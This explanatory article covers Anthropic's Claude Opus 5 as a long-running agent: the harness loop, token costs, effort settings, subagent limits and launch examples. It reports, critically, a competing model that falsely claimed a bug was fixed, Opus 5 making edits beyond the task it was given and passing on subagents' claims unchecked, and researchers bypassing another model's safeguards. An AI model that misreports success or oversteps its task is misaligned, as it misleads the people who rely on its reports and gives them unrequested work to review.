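# Claude Opus 5 as a long-running agent, and the developer tools released with it

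## What Anthropic announced on 24 July 2026

Claude Opus 5 is a large language model made by the US company Anthropic. Anthropic released it on 24 July 2026 in its chat apps, in its coding tool Claude Code and through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their own software. People can chat with it, but much of its intended use is in agents. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task by itself, running commands, reading files and searching, while a person checks on it occasionally or only at the end. A long-running agent works on one task for anything from minutes to days.

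### How an agent works

A language model on its own turns text into more text. To make an agent of it, a developer puts it inside a harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls, returns the results and decides when the run ends. Claude Code is one such harness. Suppose the task is to repair a program whose tests fail. One round of work goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the whole conversation so far: the standing instructions, the list of tools, the user's request and everything that has happened since.
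2. The model reads it and replies with a tool call, a structured request such as "run the test suite".
3. The harness runs the tests. The model has no access to the machine except through such requests.
4. The harness adds the model's reply and the test output to the end of the conversation, and returns to the first step.

The loop stops when the model replies without calling a tool or when the run reaches a limit the developer set. The model retains nothing between rounds, so its only information about the task is the text the harness resends, which includes the model's own reasoning. In its migration guide for Opus 5, Anthropic tells developers to return the model's thinking blocks complete and unmodified along with the tool results. The API rejects the request if they have edited the blocks.

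Most of what makes long tasks hard follows from this design. Suppose that an agent gets each round right 99 times in 100, and that one unrepaired mistake spoils the task. If it never repairs a mistake, its chance of success over 200 rounds is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. But an agent sees the results of what it did and can go back. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, lasting errors fall to one in a thousand rounds and the chance of success rises to about 82%. This calculation is optimistic in one respect, because it treats the rounds as independent. If an agent misreads a log in round 5, the misreading stays in its conversation and later steps build on it. So the longer the task, the more it matters that a model checks its own work.

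The conversation also has to fit in the model's context window, which is the most text the model can take into account at once. The window is measured in tokens, the units in which models read and write text, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. If a conversation starts at 10,000 tokens and every round adds 2,000, it is 408,000 tokens long by the 200th round. One big log file can take up as much room as twenty ordinary rounds. Once the window is full, the harness has to drop or summarise part of the conversation, and the agent carries on without those details.

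The harness sends the whole conversation in every round, so the developer pays for the earlier parts again each time. With a starting length of *c* tokens, *d* tokens added per round and *n* rounds, the total input is *nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2, which for long runs grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. In the example, the total is 41.8 million tokens, although the conversation never exceeds 408,000. With prompt caching, Anthropic stores the processed form of the conversation's unchanged beginning and, on Opus 5, charges a tenth of the normal input price for rereading it. The saving depends on that beginning, which includes the list of tools, staying exactly the same.

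An agent can also start subagents, additional instances of a model that each do part of the work. This keeps the main conversation shorter, but each subagent adds its own token costs.

### The models around it

Anthropic already offered several other models when it released Opus 5. The date below for Opus 4.8 comes from Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps, and the other dates come from its *Claude Platform release notes*, which list changes to the API.

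| Model | Released in 2026 | Price per million tokens, input / output | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | $5 / $25 | General |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | $10 / $50 | General |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | $10 / $50 | Selected partners |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | $2 / $10 | General |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | $5 / $25 | General |

Opus 5's direct predecessor, Opus 4.8, was only eight weeks old, and Anthropic had itself presented that model as an upgrade of Opus 4.7 at an unchanged price. By July, Opus 4.8 was in an awkward position. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) put Sonnet 5's performance close to that of Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5 cost two fifths as much per token. Sonnet 5's token prices of $2 and $10 were introductory at first, but Anthropic made them permanent on 10 August. Fable 5 was stronger than Opus 4.8 and twice as expensive. A new Opus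 model had to justify the middle price. The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price* similarly describes Opus 5 as filling the gap between the expensive Fable tier and the budget Sonnet tier.

Anthropic keeps Mythos 5 from the public because hackers might misuse it, and sells Fable 5 as a scaled-down version with less cybersecurity risk, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026). Fable 5 runs behind safety classifiers, separate systems that check requests and outputs and can stop the model from answering. Remote OpenClaw, a vendor's blog and so a weaker source, lists Mythos 5 without these classifiers and at the same price as Fable 5. Only participants in a programme called Project Glasswing have access to Mythos 5.

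The US government put export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported that they could bypass its safeguards. Anthropic took it off the market on 12 June and restored access to both models on 1 July. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* that business customers complained about how many tokens Fable 5 used. Those customers were an obvious market for a cheaper model that performed nearly as well.

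### Specification and price

At launch, Anthropic's developer documentation page *Claude Opus 5* listed a context window of 1 million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens per response. The model accepts text and images and produces text. The full context window is on by default, with no surcharge for long prompts. The model's knowledge cutoff is May 2026, four months later than that of Fable 5 or Sonnet 5, so Opus 5, the middle-priced of the three, had better information about very recent software.

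Input costs $5 per million tokens and output $25, the same as for Opus 4.8. For agents, the cache prices matter about as much. Storing text costs $6.25 per million tokens for five minutes or $10 for an hour, and rereading it costs $0.50 per million. At these rates, input for the 200-round example would cost $209 without a cache and about $23 with a cache that lasts throughout. Nearly $21 of that $23 is for rereading. Both totals exclude output. Fast mode costs twice as much and runs the model at about two and a half times the default speed.

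General access to Opus 5 does not require customers to let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Fable 5, so some firms with strict confidentiality rules cannot use that model.

According to the migration guide, Opus 5 still lacked support for two features of Opus 4.8 at the end of August 2026. One is web fetch, Anthropic's ready-made tool for retrieving the contents of a web page. Its absence is odd in a model for agents, although developers can supply their own fetching tool through the harness. The other is Priority Tier, a service class that gives a customer's requests precedence.

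The two API features released the same day are in beta, so developers must switch them on with a beta header, a line added to the request. Mid-conversation tool changes let a developer add or remove an agent's tools between turns without losing the prompt cache. Automatic fallback reruns a request on another model when a safety classifier declines it. Neither feature is exclusive to Opus 5. Tool changes also work on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Developers could already opt in to an earlier form of fallback from the launch of Fable 5 in June, and the July release added a setting that picks the substitute model for them.

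### The two claims

Anthropic pitched Opus 5 in two ways at once, and each has its own yardstick.

In the description attached to the web page of *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, which a search engine would show under a link, Anthropic calls the model "a step change improvement for the Opus tier powering long-running agents". The release notes have a shorter version, "a step-change improvement over Claude Opus 4.8". On the documentation page, Anthropic says the gains are largest in deep reasoning, in agentic and long-horizon tasks, and in how much the results improve when the model uses more tokens on a problem. All of these claims compare Opus 5 with the previous Opus.

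Anthropic opens *Introducing Claude Opus 5* by saying that the model "comes close" to Fable 5 in intelligence and costs half as much, and presents it as a model for everyday use. Long tasks come up mostly in the quotations from early customers. Anthropic itself uses the phrase "long-running" only once, in the passage on biological risk, where it says that the model "still shows important limitations on long-running, autonomous research tasks".

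That admission deserves some weight, even though it was meant to reassure readers about misuse. Anthropic's advice on choosing a model is consistent with it. Forlini reported that the company still recommended Fable 5 for more advanced projects, including those that a model might handle by itself for days. The older blurb for Fable 5, still on the product page of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, advertises the model for "days-long, complex, and asynchronous tasks". So the step change is an improvement within the Opus tier, and Anthropic did not present Opus 5 as its best model for the longest unattended work.

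"Step change" has no agreed size, and Anthropic uses this kind of language freely. Its Opus product page, *Claude Opus 5.5*, credits Opus 4.8 with the autonomy to keep working on long-running tasks and describes Opus 5.5 as "powering long-running, highly capable agents", almost the same phrase Anthropic had used for Opus 5. The wording is nearly formulaic and is poor evidence by itself. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be tested, though, because they cost the same per token and anyone with API access could run both on the same long task.

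Opus 5 is exactly half the price of Fable 5 per token, at $5 against $10 for input and $25 against $50 for output. The cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. In *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, gives average costs per task of $2.03 for Opus 5 and $2.75 for Fable 5, a saving of about a quarter, on a broad set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic itself reports that Opus 5 cost half as much per task as Fable 5 on one coding benchmark and just over a third as much on a test of computer use, so the discount varies a lot with the kind of work. The price per token is unchanged from Opus 4.8, but software moved over from that model without adjustment can cost more to run, because Opus 5 reasons before answering unless the developer turns this off, and Anthropic bills the reasoning as output.

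Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Fable 5 on 13 benchmarks, and Opus 5 scored higher on eight, by SiliconANGLE's count. If anything, calling Opus 5 "close" to Fable 5 in ability understates that result. But a benchmark lead is weak evidence of how well a model handles work that lasts for days, and Anthropic continued to recommend Fable 5 for such work.

### The successor

Opus 5 was the newest Opus model for 60 days. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Opus 5. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic put the saving on typical workloads at 40%, because the newer model also uses fewer tokens per task. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, noted that the price of rereading cached text fell more steeply, from $0.50 to $0.20 per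 million tokens. Anthropic says such rereading is a large share of the cost of long-running agents. This is consistent with the 200-round example, where the new prices cut the input cost from about $23 to about $10, before counting any saving in tokens.

By late November, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* documentation page labelled the model "legacy". It remains available at its original price, and Anthropic has promised not to retire it before 24 July 2027. The company now points most developers to Opus 5.5 for new work, and its *Models overview* lists Fable 5.2, at $8 and $40, for demanding reasoning and long-horizon agents.

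## How Opus 5 behaves during a long task

Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says developers can mostly keep the instructions they wrote for Opus 4.8 when they move an agent to Opus 5. The habits that most often need adjusting are useful ones taken too far. Opus 5 checks its work, extends it, hands parts of it to subagents and reports on it more than earlier Opus models did, and the customer pays for the tokens. The guide has no figures on how often any of this happens, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which was released with the model and covers its safety and capability tests, has a few measurements.

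### Checking its own work

Opus 5 tests and rereads its work without being told to. Anthropic quotes an early customer who had the model build web pages. Before handing them over, Opus 5 opened the pages in a browser at desktop and phone widths, found a checkout button that was off the screen and a product that was too far down on the phone, and fixed both.

Opus 5 already checks its work, so a developer's old instructions to "double-check your answer" or end every task with a verification step make it check the same thing twice. Anthropic advises deleting such lines, along with any that tell the model to have a subagent verify its work, and says this saves tokens with no loss in quality. The waste grows with the length of the run. Near the end of the 200-round example, one needless round costs about 20 cents just for rereading the conversation.

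Anthropic made a matching change to Claude Code. Since launch week, only the user can start the built-in verification and code-review commands, which the model used to start by itself, according to Anthropic's *Week 30 · July 20–24, 2026* (2026).

Deleting instructions may not fully fix the problem. Anthropic says that staff who tried early versions of the model reported loops in which it kept reconsidering its answer and rechecking things it had already verified, especially at higher effort levels.

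The guide extends the same advice to verification steps that developers have built into the harness, but some caution seems sensible here. Unlike a second request for the model to check its work, a test suite that the harness runs automatically takes little compute and doesn't depend on the model having understood the task.

Opus 5 also announces corrections to its earlier statements more than its predecessors. For products where this would annoy users, Anthropic suggests telling the model to mention a correction only if the error would change the user's code, conclusions or decisions, and to fix other errors silently.

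### Finishing the task, and going past it

On large coding jobs, Opus 5 completes the work instead of leaving stubs, which are placeholder functions to be filled in later. According to the guide, it does best when it gets the complete specification at the start and isn't interrupted. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but it may be because a new requirement in round 120 forces the model to undo work based on other assumptions, while the abandoned decisions remain in the conversation it rereads.

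In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic recommends giving the model specifications as code where possible. The code can be a detailed test suite, a function from another project to port, or an HTML mock-up of a page. He says a mock-up usually produces better results than a description or a screenshot.

The drawback is that Opus 5 can add steps nobody requested or substitute its own idea of what the task should be. This habit shows up in its results on FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks that Cognition built from real changes to open-source projects. The agent gets a project and a description of one issue, and works alone until it has a finished change. Hidden tests check whether the change works, and a second model grades its quality and deducts points for edits outside the task. Opus 5 got its best score on the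 main set, 53.4%, at medium effort, and its scores declined above high effort. Anthropic attributes the decline to the model making more changes than the task required, such as reorganising code it could have left alone.

When Anthropic added a brief instruction to stay within the task, performance recovered on most of the affected tasks. Anthropic concludes that the problem is not mainly a limitation of the model. To its credit, it published the scores without the instruction, but it didn't publish the scores with it, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A developer who hasn't read the guide still gets the original behaviour. Even good unrequested edits add code to review, and in an unattended run nobody objects to them until the work is done.

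For narrow tasks, Anthropic recommends a more detailed instruction, under which the model should do what the user asked, make routine decisions itself and check in only when two readings of the request would lead to materially different work. If the request looks mistaken or the model sees a better approach, it should say so in a sentence and carry on with the original task. It should also finish the whole job, a requirement that guards against doing too little. Some outside testers reported that the model investigated too little or left instructions partly undone. The model may do too much on some tasks and too little on others, and Anthropic doesn't say how often either happens.

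### Delegating to subagents

Opus 5 starts subagents more readily than earlier models. Whether this helps depends on how much the subagent needs to know. A subagent normally starts with an empty conversation, receives only the instructions the main agent writes, and returns only its final message. It can read dozens of files without filling the main agent's context window, and several subagents can work at the same time. But if a job takes only three tool calls, the main agent could do it itself without having to explain the background, have the subagent reread the files, or read a report afterward. Even in the Anthropic tests where teams of agents do well, they reach a given score sooner but at higher cost.

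It is also unclear how far Opus 5's self-checking extends to work it delegates. Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the system card's alignment section with internal records. Mythos 5's review cited internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it would study multi-agent settings in future assessments.

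The guide suggests instructing the model to delegate only large, independent pieces of work, such as an investigation across many files. The model should not use subagents to check its own work or to do anything it could finish in a handful of tool calls, and it should favor using one subagent over several.

Instructions only guide the model, so developers can also set hard limits. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* documents three of these limits for the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the software behind Claude Code.

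| Limit | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Depth: subagents that start their own subagents | 3 layers below the main agent | A subagent in the lowest layer has to do its work itself |
| Number running at once | 20 | Claude Code refuses to start another until the number falls |
| Spending | No limit | Claude Code starts no more subagents, stops those in the background and ends the run with an error |

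The first two limits don't cap the total cost, because the main agent can start another twenty subagents after the first twenty finish, and keep going. Only the spending limit stops that, and it is off unless the developer sets it. Even then, the final cost can slightly exceed the limit. Reaching the limit ends the whole run, so a developer who sets it too low pays for an unfinished task. Anthropic's sample program sets a depth of 1, so that subagents cannot start others, and allows five subagents at a time and $5 in total spending.

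Anthropic reports that the limit of 20 was one of the changes to Claude Code in launch week, when the spending cap began to stop subagents as well. Older versions lack some of these protections, so the guide tells developers to update before they run an agent on Opus 5.

When the model is Opus 5, Claude Code also adds a line to its own instructions telling the model not to start subagents unless someone asks. Developers who write their own system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the conversation, don't get this line and have to supply an equivalent. Anthropic includes the line in Claude Code even though it lists coordinating subagents among the model's strengths.

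### Narration and length

Opus 5 tends to announce what it is about to do, and its messages during a task are often longer than those of earlier models. Its answers to users are also longer, as are the reports and summaries it saves as files. However, one early customer, whose agent does open-ended analysis, found its responses more concise than those of Opus 4.8.

In an agent, the extra words also add to the cost of every later round. If the model writes 200 unnecessary tokens per round in the 200-round example, writing them costs $1, and storing and rereading them costs about $2 more, even if the cache lasts for the whole task.

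Lowering the effort setting is the obvious remedy, but it doesn't work reliably. Effort governs how much the model thinks, and a model that thinks less can still write a long answer. Anthropic therefore advises developers to ask for the length they want, with separate instructions for each kind of text:

- For answers, a short request to be brief, keep caveats short and give a summary unless the user wants depth. In a long system prompt, a one-line reminder near the end helps.
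- For progress updates, a description of when to write them. Anthropic's version asks for one sentence before the first tool call, then an update only when the model finds something important or changes direction, and a final message that opens with the outcome.
- For files, an instruction to match the length to the task and leave out filler, repeated summaries and boilerplate.

Examples of the style a developer wants tend to work better than a list of things to avoid. Some updates may still be worth keeping. Someone who checks on a run after six hours needs to learn quickly what has happened, and a few well-placed updates are more useful for that than a complete log of tool calls.

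Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists progress updates among the behaviours that differ in Opus 5.5, so instructions that suit Opus 5 may need adjusting again for that model.

### Fewer standing instructions

Anthropic also advises developers to cut detailed instructions more generally. Shihipar writes that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

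His main reason is that the instructions had begun to contradict each other. In records of Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, a single request could include instructions both to add documentation where appropriate and to leave comments out of the code. The model usually worked out what the user wanted, but this took more reasoning. The old system prompt banned comments by default and limited any comment to one short line. This prevented many bad comments from older models, but it was wrong for complicated code that needs explaining. The new instruction is to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code.

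Shihipar also recommends loading information only when the agent needs it, which he calls progressive disclosure. In Claude Code, a project can have a file called CLAUDE.md with notes for the model. He suggests keeping it short, with a description of the project and any pitfalls a newcomer would not spot from the files. Longer guidance, such as how to verify a particular kind of change, goes in a separate file called a skill, which the model opens when the subject comes up. Similarly, the model searches for the full definitions of some of Claude Code's tools before using them for the first time.

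Cutting standing instructions directly saves only a little money. With caching, rereading 10,000 tokens of instructions over 200 rounds costs about $1. Better reasons to cut them are to reduce contradictions and leave more room in the context window.

How many instructions to cut depends on what they were for. Shihipar says Anthropic originally wrote strong rules to prevent the worst outcomes, such as deleted files. A model could delete the wrong files once in several thousand runs without visibly changing its average on a coding evaluation, so "no measurable loss" is weak evidence that such rules can be safely removed. In his advice on skills, he does make an exception for highly important areas. A developer with a rule against a rare but serious mistake has good reason to keep the rule, or at least to test for that mistake directly before deleting it.

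Anthropic tells developers to delete most of their instructions, but in a guide to one of the same models it also offers several new paragraphs to paste in. The instructions to delete mostly explain how to do a job that a competent model can already do, while the new ones mostly state preferences that it can't infer, such as how long a report should be or how much delegation the customer will pay for.

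Preferences left in old prompts can also cause problems. For example, if a code-review prompt says to report only serious issues, Opus 5 may follow it literally and leave out real bugs. Anthropic recommends asking the model to report every issue, then filtering the results in a second pass.

### The three launch examples

Anthropic illustrated these habits at launch with three cases, chosen from what it says were many in its own evaluations and early customers' testing. It doesn't say how often the model tried something comparable and failed, so the cases show what Opus 5 can do but not how reliably it does it. The first comes from Frontier-Bench, a set of 74 difficult computer tasks on which the model averaged 44.4% in Anthropic's best run.

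In one task, Opus 5 had to turn a drawing of a machine part into code that rebuilds the part as a 3D model in FreeCAD, a design program. The set-up deliberately gave the model no way to look at the drawing. Opus 5 wrote its own image-analysis software, extracted the shapes from the raw pixel values and reconstructed the part. Anthropic reports that it did this repeatedly, and that no competing model succeeded in five attempts with the same set-up.

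This is the best supported of the three. The benchmark, now called Terminal-Bench 3.0, grades the finished files in a separate environment from the one the agent works in, so success doesn't rest on the model's own report. A larger test, of 1,000 tasks from BenchCAD, also supports it. Models write code to reproduce a part from pictures of it, and the score measures how closely the two shapes overlap, with 1 as a perfect match. Without tools, Opus 5 scored 0.366 and Mythos 5 scored 0.378. When Anthropic let them crop the images and run code, Opus 5 rose to 0.821 and Mythos 5 only to 0.678. Opus 5's advantage seems to come more from measuring and checking with tools than from seeing.

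The comparison with competitors is weaker. A model that can solve a task one time in five will fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time. Anthropic names neither the competitors nor the task, and the public task list in *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026) includes at least four tasks involving computer-aided design. The restriction is also artificial, since Opus 5 accepts images and a customer would normally let it see the drawing.

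The programmer Simon Willison, who had not yet tested the model thoroughly, guessed from this anecdote that it "might be relentlessly proactive". That trait is useful for a problem like the missing viewer, which the model was free to solve, but it could be a drawback in a company's systems, where people put some obstacles in place on purpose.

Anthropic gave Opus 5 a real bug in a popular open-source package manager, a program that installs other software. The model found the underlying cause and fixed an unusual case that the community's patch had missed. A competing model fixed only the visible symptom and then reported the bug resolved.

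The competitor's error, falsely reporting success, is the most harmful kind in unattended work because nobody has a reason to check again. The case is evidence that Opus 5 can trace a fault to its source, and going beyond the community's fix was useful here. On other tasks, the same tendency leads to unrequested edits, which lowered its FrontierCode score. Outsiders can't check the account, however, because Anthropic doesn't identify the software or the bug, or say whether the project's maintainers accepted the fix. It also describes only one comparison with one unnamed model, which might have done better on a second attempt.

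An engineer at a trading firm had Opus 5 write the market data feed for a new exchange. This software receives the exchange's stream of prices and orders and translates it for the firm's systems. Opus 5 wrote it in a single session, though earlier models had failed even with extensive plans from the engineer. It had no live data to test against, so it built a test harness, a program that runs sample data through the new code and checks the results.

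This example comes closest to the work Anthropic is selling, a substantial job for a real customer in which the model had no way to check its work and made one. But a test that the model writes for itself can repeat the errors in its code. If the exchange sent prices in hundredths of a cent and the model treated them as cents, it would make the same mistake in both the translator and the sample data, and every test would pass. Real data from the exchange would expose the error, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the feed later worked with any.

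## Controlling how much the model thinks

Developers can control how much work Opus 5 puts into a request with two API settings. One turns thinking on or off, and the other, called effort, sets how much the model thinks and does. A poor choice matters more in an agent than in a chat, because it may affect hundreds of requests.

### Adaptive thinking

With thinking on, the model works through a problem in its own words before it answers. It can try an approach, check an intermediate result and start again. Anthropic's *Thinking* recommends this for proofs, tricky bugs and long agentic tasks, where the first approach is often not the best.

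Thinking on Opus 5 is adaptive, meaning the model decides on each request whether to think and for how long. A simple factual question may get no thinking, while a difficult bug gets a lot. Some older Claude models let developers set a fixed budget of thinking tokens, but Opus 5 rejects requests that set one.

The model can also think between tool calls. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, a user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. The model works out that it needs to multiply and calls a calculator, which returns $7,500. It thinks again and queries a database, which returns an average of $5,200. After thinking a third time, it reports that the total is 44% above average. If it could think only at the start, it would have to do all its reasoning before seeing either result.

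In a long run, the first request after a new user message typically carries most of the reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. The model can skip thinking on requests that only return tool results, even at the highest effort levels, and it tends to think less per request as the conversation grows. The late-July version of *Steering thinking* said that the model "always" thinks at the top two levels, but the current version says that no level guarantees thinking on every request. Anthropic doesn't report whether thinking less later in a run hurts results, but that is when an early misreading has had the most time to do damage.

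Developers never see the raw reasoning. Each thinking block contains an encrypted copy of it, and the readable part is empty by default. A developer can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. Anthropic bills for the full reasoning either way.

### The five effort levels

Anthropic's *Effort* gives typical uses for each level across its models.

| Level | Thinking | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
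| low | Minimal, with none on simple tasks | Simple jobs that need speed and low cost, such as a subagent's |
| medium | Moderate, sometimes none on simple queries | Agentic tasks that balance speed, cost and performance |
| high (default) | On most requests that benefit from it | Complex reasoning, difficult coding, agentic tasks |
| xhigh | More often and deeper than at high | Coding and agentic tasks of over 30 minutes, with budgets of millions of tokens |
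| max | Most often and deepest, with no limit on length | Tasks that need the deepest possible reasoning |

Effort affects the model's actions as well as its thinking. At lower levels, the model makes fewer tool calls and combines several operations into one. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* adds that effort affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it goes before checking in with the user. At lower effort, it is more likely to ask for missing context than to use tokens finding it. That is often fine in a chat, but an unattended agent that stops at midnight to ask a question may wait until morning for the answer, so low effort is risky for the main agent in a long run.

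The effort levels guide the model but don't set a fixed number of tokens. At low effort, it still thinks about a sufficiently hard problem, but less than it would at high effort.

Anthropic advises starting Opus 5 at the high setting, even for agents, and moving up to xhigh for demanding coding and agentic work. It advised starting coding agents on Opus 4.8 at xhigh, so a developer who keeps that setting for Opus 5 may be paying for thinking the task doesn't need. Anthropic also encourages using low and medium liberally on Opus 5 wherever a developer's own tests show that quality holds. Code review is one candidate, since Anthropic reports that the model remains accurate at finding bugs at lower settings.

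To choose an effort level, a developer can do an effort sweep, running the same tasks at each level and comparing the results. For long tasks, cost per finished task is a better measure than cost per request, because a cheap request saves no money if the agent needs three more rounds to fix its work.

Anthropic says in its migration guide that the max level can bring gains on the most demanding tasks, but that it may show diminishing returns from the extra tokens and can lead to overthinking on simpler tasks. Opus 5 did best at medium on FrontierCode, which suggests that the warning also applies to some serious coding work. Max makes most sense for a hard problem on which a developer has already measured a gain over xhigh.

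### What changed from Opus 4.8

Two of the changes can make code written for Opus 4.8 fail on Opus 5. Thinking is now on by default, and developers can't turn it off at xhigh or max effort. According to OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API, Opus 5 is the first Opus model with thinking on by default.

| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, if the request doesn't mention it | Off | On | On |
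| Effort levels at which developers can turn it off | All | low, medium, high | None |
| Default effort | high | high | medium |

The API returns an error if a request combines disabled thinking with xhigh or max effort. It checks each request separately, so a harness that keeps thinking off and raises effort to those levels only for difficult steps could run for an hour and then fail at the first difficult step.

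Opus 5 was an intermediate step toward making thinking permanent. Fable 5 already had thinking permanently on in June, and in September Opus 5.5 removed the option to disable it, so developers who keep thinking off on Opus 5 won't be able to do so when they move to Opus 5.5. The default effort also changed, so a request that doesn't set it runs one level lower on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5.

Because Opus 5 thinks by default, its replies can begin with one or more thinking blocks before the answer. Programs that treat the first block as the answer worked on Opus 4.8 with thinking off, but on Opus 5 they may pick up an empty thinking block and break. Looking for blocks labelled as text, wherever they come in the reply, fixes this.

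The API requires thinking blocks to be returned unmodified during tool use because the model pauses mid-response when it calls a tool, then continues that response once the result comes back. The encrypted copy in the block lets Anthropic's servers restore the reasoning that led to the call. The API rejects missing, reordered or edited blocks. This includes empty blocks, which a developer might otherwise strip out to tidy the conversation. The safest method is to store the model's whole message and return it unchanged.

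A related rule is that a turn has to stay in one thinking mode, and Anthropic treats a whole chain of tool calls as one turn. If an agent works through 200 rounds after a single user message, all 200 belong to the same turn. If the harness switches thinking on or off partway through, the API runs the request without thinking and returns no error, which makes this rule easier to miss. Anthropic suggests checking the response for thinking blocks to see whether thinking was active. Their absence proves little on a model that sometimes skips thinking even when it is enabled, so it is better to settle the mode before the run starts.

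### What goes wrong with thinking off

Some developers will want to turn thinking off to save time and money, but Anthropic warns that Opus 5 then occasionally writes a tool call into its ordinary text instead of issuing it as a structured request. This is particularly bad for agents because the tool doesn't run, yet the API reports a normal, completed response.

If this happens in round 40 of the program-repair task, when the model is about to run the test suite, the harness receives a message with no tool call in it. A simple harness treats that as the end of the task and stops before the tests are run. A more persistent harness prompts the model to continue, but the stray text stays in the conversation. Anthropic says later turns are affected as well, without saying how. The model might assume the tests have already been run, or copy the faulty format so that later calls aren't run either.

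Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens, only that it is most common in work with many tool calls, such as search. Even if it happened in only one round in a thousand, a run of 200 rounds would have about an 18% chance of losing at least one call.

With thinking off, the model can also leave internal formatting tags in its visible answer. Telling it not to think makes this worse, so developers should delete any such instruction from their prompts. Anthropic offers a prompt instruction to reduce both problems for developers who must keep thinking off. It lets the model write a brief sentence before a tool call, has it say so when no tool fits the request, and bans internal tags in general terms, which works better than naming the thinking tags specifically.

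Anthropic's main advice is to leave thinking on and lower the effort. For most tasks, Anthropic says, thinking at low effort gives better results than turning thinking off, and the cost is similar. If that holds for a developer's own work, there is little reason to turn thinking off in an agent.

### What thinking costs

Anthropic bills thinking tokens as output, at $25 per million on Opus 5. Suppose an uncached request has 20,000 input tokens and a visible answer of 2,000 tokens, and that with thinking on, the model first generates 6,000 tokens of reasoning.

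| | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking on, output limit of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input cost (20,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Thinking tokens | 0 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Visible answer | 2,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | None |
| Output cost | $0.05 | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| Total | $0.15 | $0.30 | $0.20 |

Thinking doubles the bill at unchanged prices because the request now produces four times as much output.

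The last column shows what can happen when a developer keeps an old setting for max_tokens, the hard cap on thinking and answer combined. A cap of 4,000 was generous for a 2,000-token answer. But if the model needs 6,000 tokens of reasoning, it reaches the cap while still thinking, and the customer pays 20 cents for a response with no answer. The API marks such responses with the stop reason "max_tokens". A harness should check for this, or it may treat a truncated response as the end of the task.

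Developers can raise the cap or lower the effort, depending on whether the request needed that much reasoning. Anthropic suggests starting with a cap of 64,000 tokens at xhigh and max effort. Each response includes a count of its thinking tokens, so developers can measure how many their own work uses before choosing settings.

The cap applies to each request separately, so it does little to limit the cost of a run. Under a cap of 64,000 tokens, 200 rounds could in principle produce 12.8 million tokens of output, which would cost $320. Few runs would come near that, but only a limit on total spending would prevent it.

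### Changing effort during a run

Long tasks usually vary in difficulty, so an agent might need deep thought to plan a change and very little to rename files afterwards. But at launch, changing the effort setting between requests could invalidate the prompt cache. Anthropic demonstrated this with a script that sends three questions about a novel. The second request read 3,546 tokens from the cache. The third, which used a different effort level, read none and stored all 3,546 again.

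The loss is much larger in a long run. By the 150th round of the earlier 200-round example, the conversation is 308,000 tokens long. Storing it again costs about $1.90, compared with 15 cents for rereading it. In July Anthropic therefore advised developers to keep one effort level for a whole conversation. To vary the thinking, they could add a line such as "Please think hard before responding" to a particular message. This keeps the cache intact, but its effect can depend on the exact wording.

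On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a better method in beta, per-message effort. The developer inserts a system message into the conversation to set a new effort level for later turns without invalidating the cache. This method works on Opus 5 through Anthropic's API and, since 3 September, Google Cloud.

Developers who can't use the beta can still change the effort cheaply if they wait until something else is about to break the cache anyway. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* recommends doing this at compaction, for example, when a summary replaces earlier parts of the conversation.

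### Fast mode

Fast mode makes the model generate output about 2.5 times as fast, at twice the price, without changing its ability. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists the price on Opus 5 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The wait for the first token doesn't get noticeably shorter.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the standard speed as 52.8 tokens per second. At that rate, the 8,000 thinking and answer tokens in the cost example take about two and a half minutes. Fast mode would cut this to about one minute and raise the cost from 30 to 60 cents.

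Fast mode helps an agent less if the agent spends much of its time running tools. If a ten-hour run consists of five hours of writing and five of waiting for tests, fast mode shortens it to seven hours at best. That is poor value when nobody is waiting for the result. Fast mode makes more sense when an engineer is waiting, but even then a lower effort level may save time and reduce the cost.

Fast mode also has its own rate limit. If an agent exceeds it, the API returns an error instead of switching to standard speed. Anthropic's SDKs retry twice by default. If both retries fail, an overnight run could stop unless the harness has its own code to continue at standard speed.

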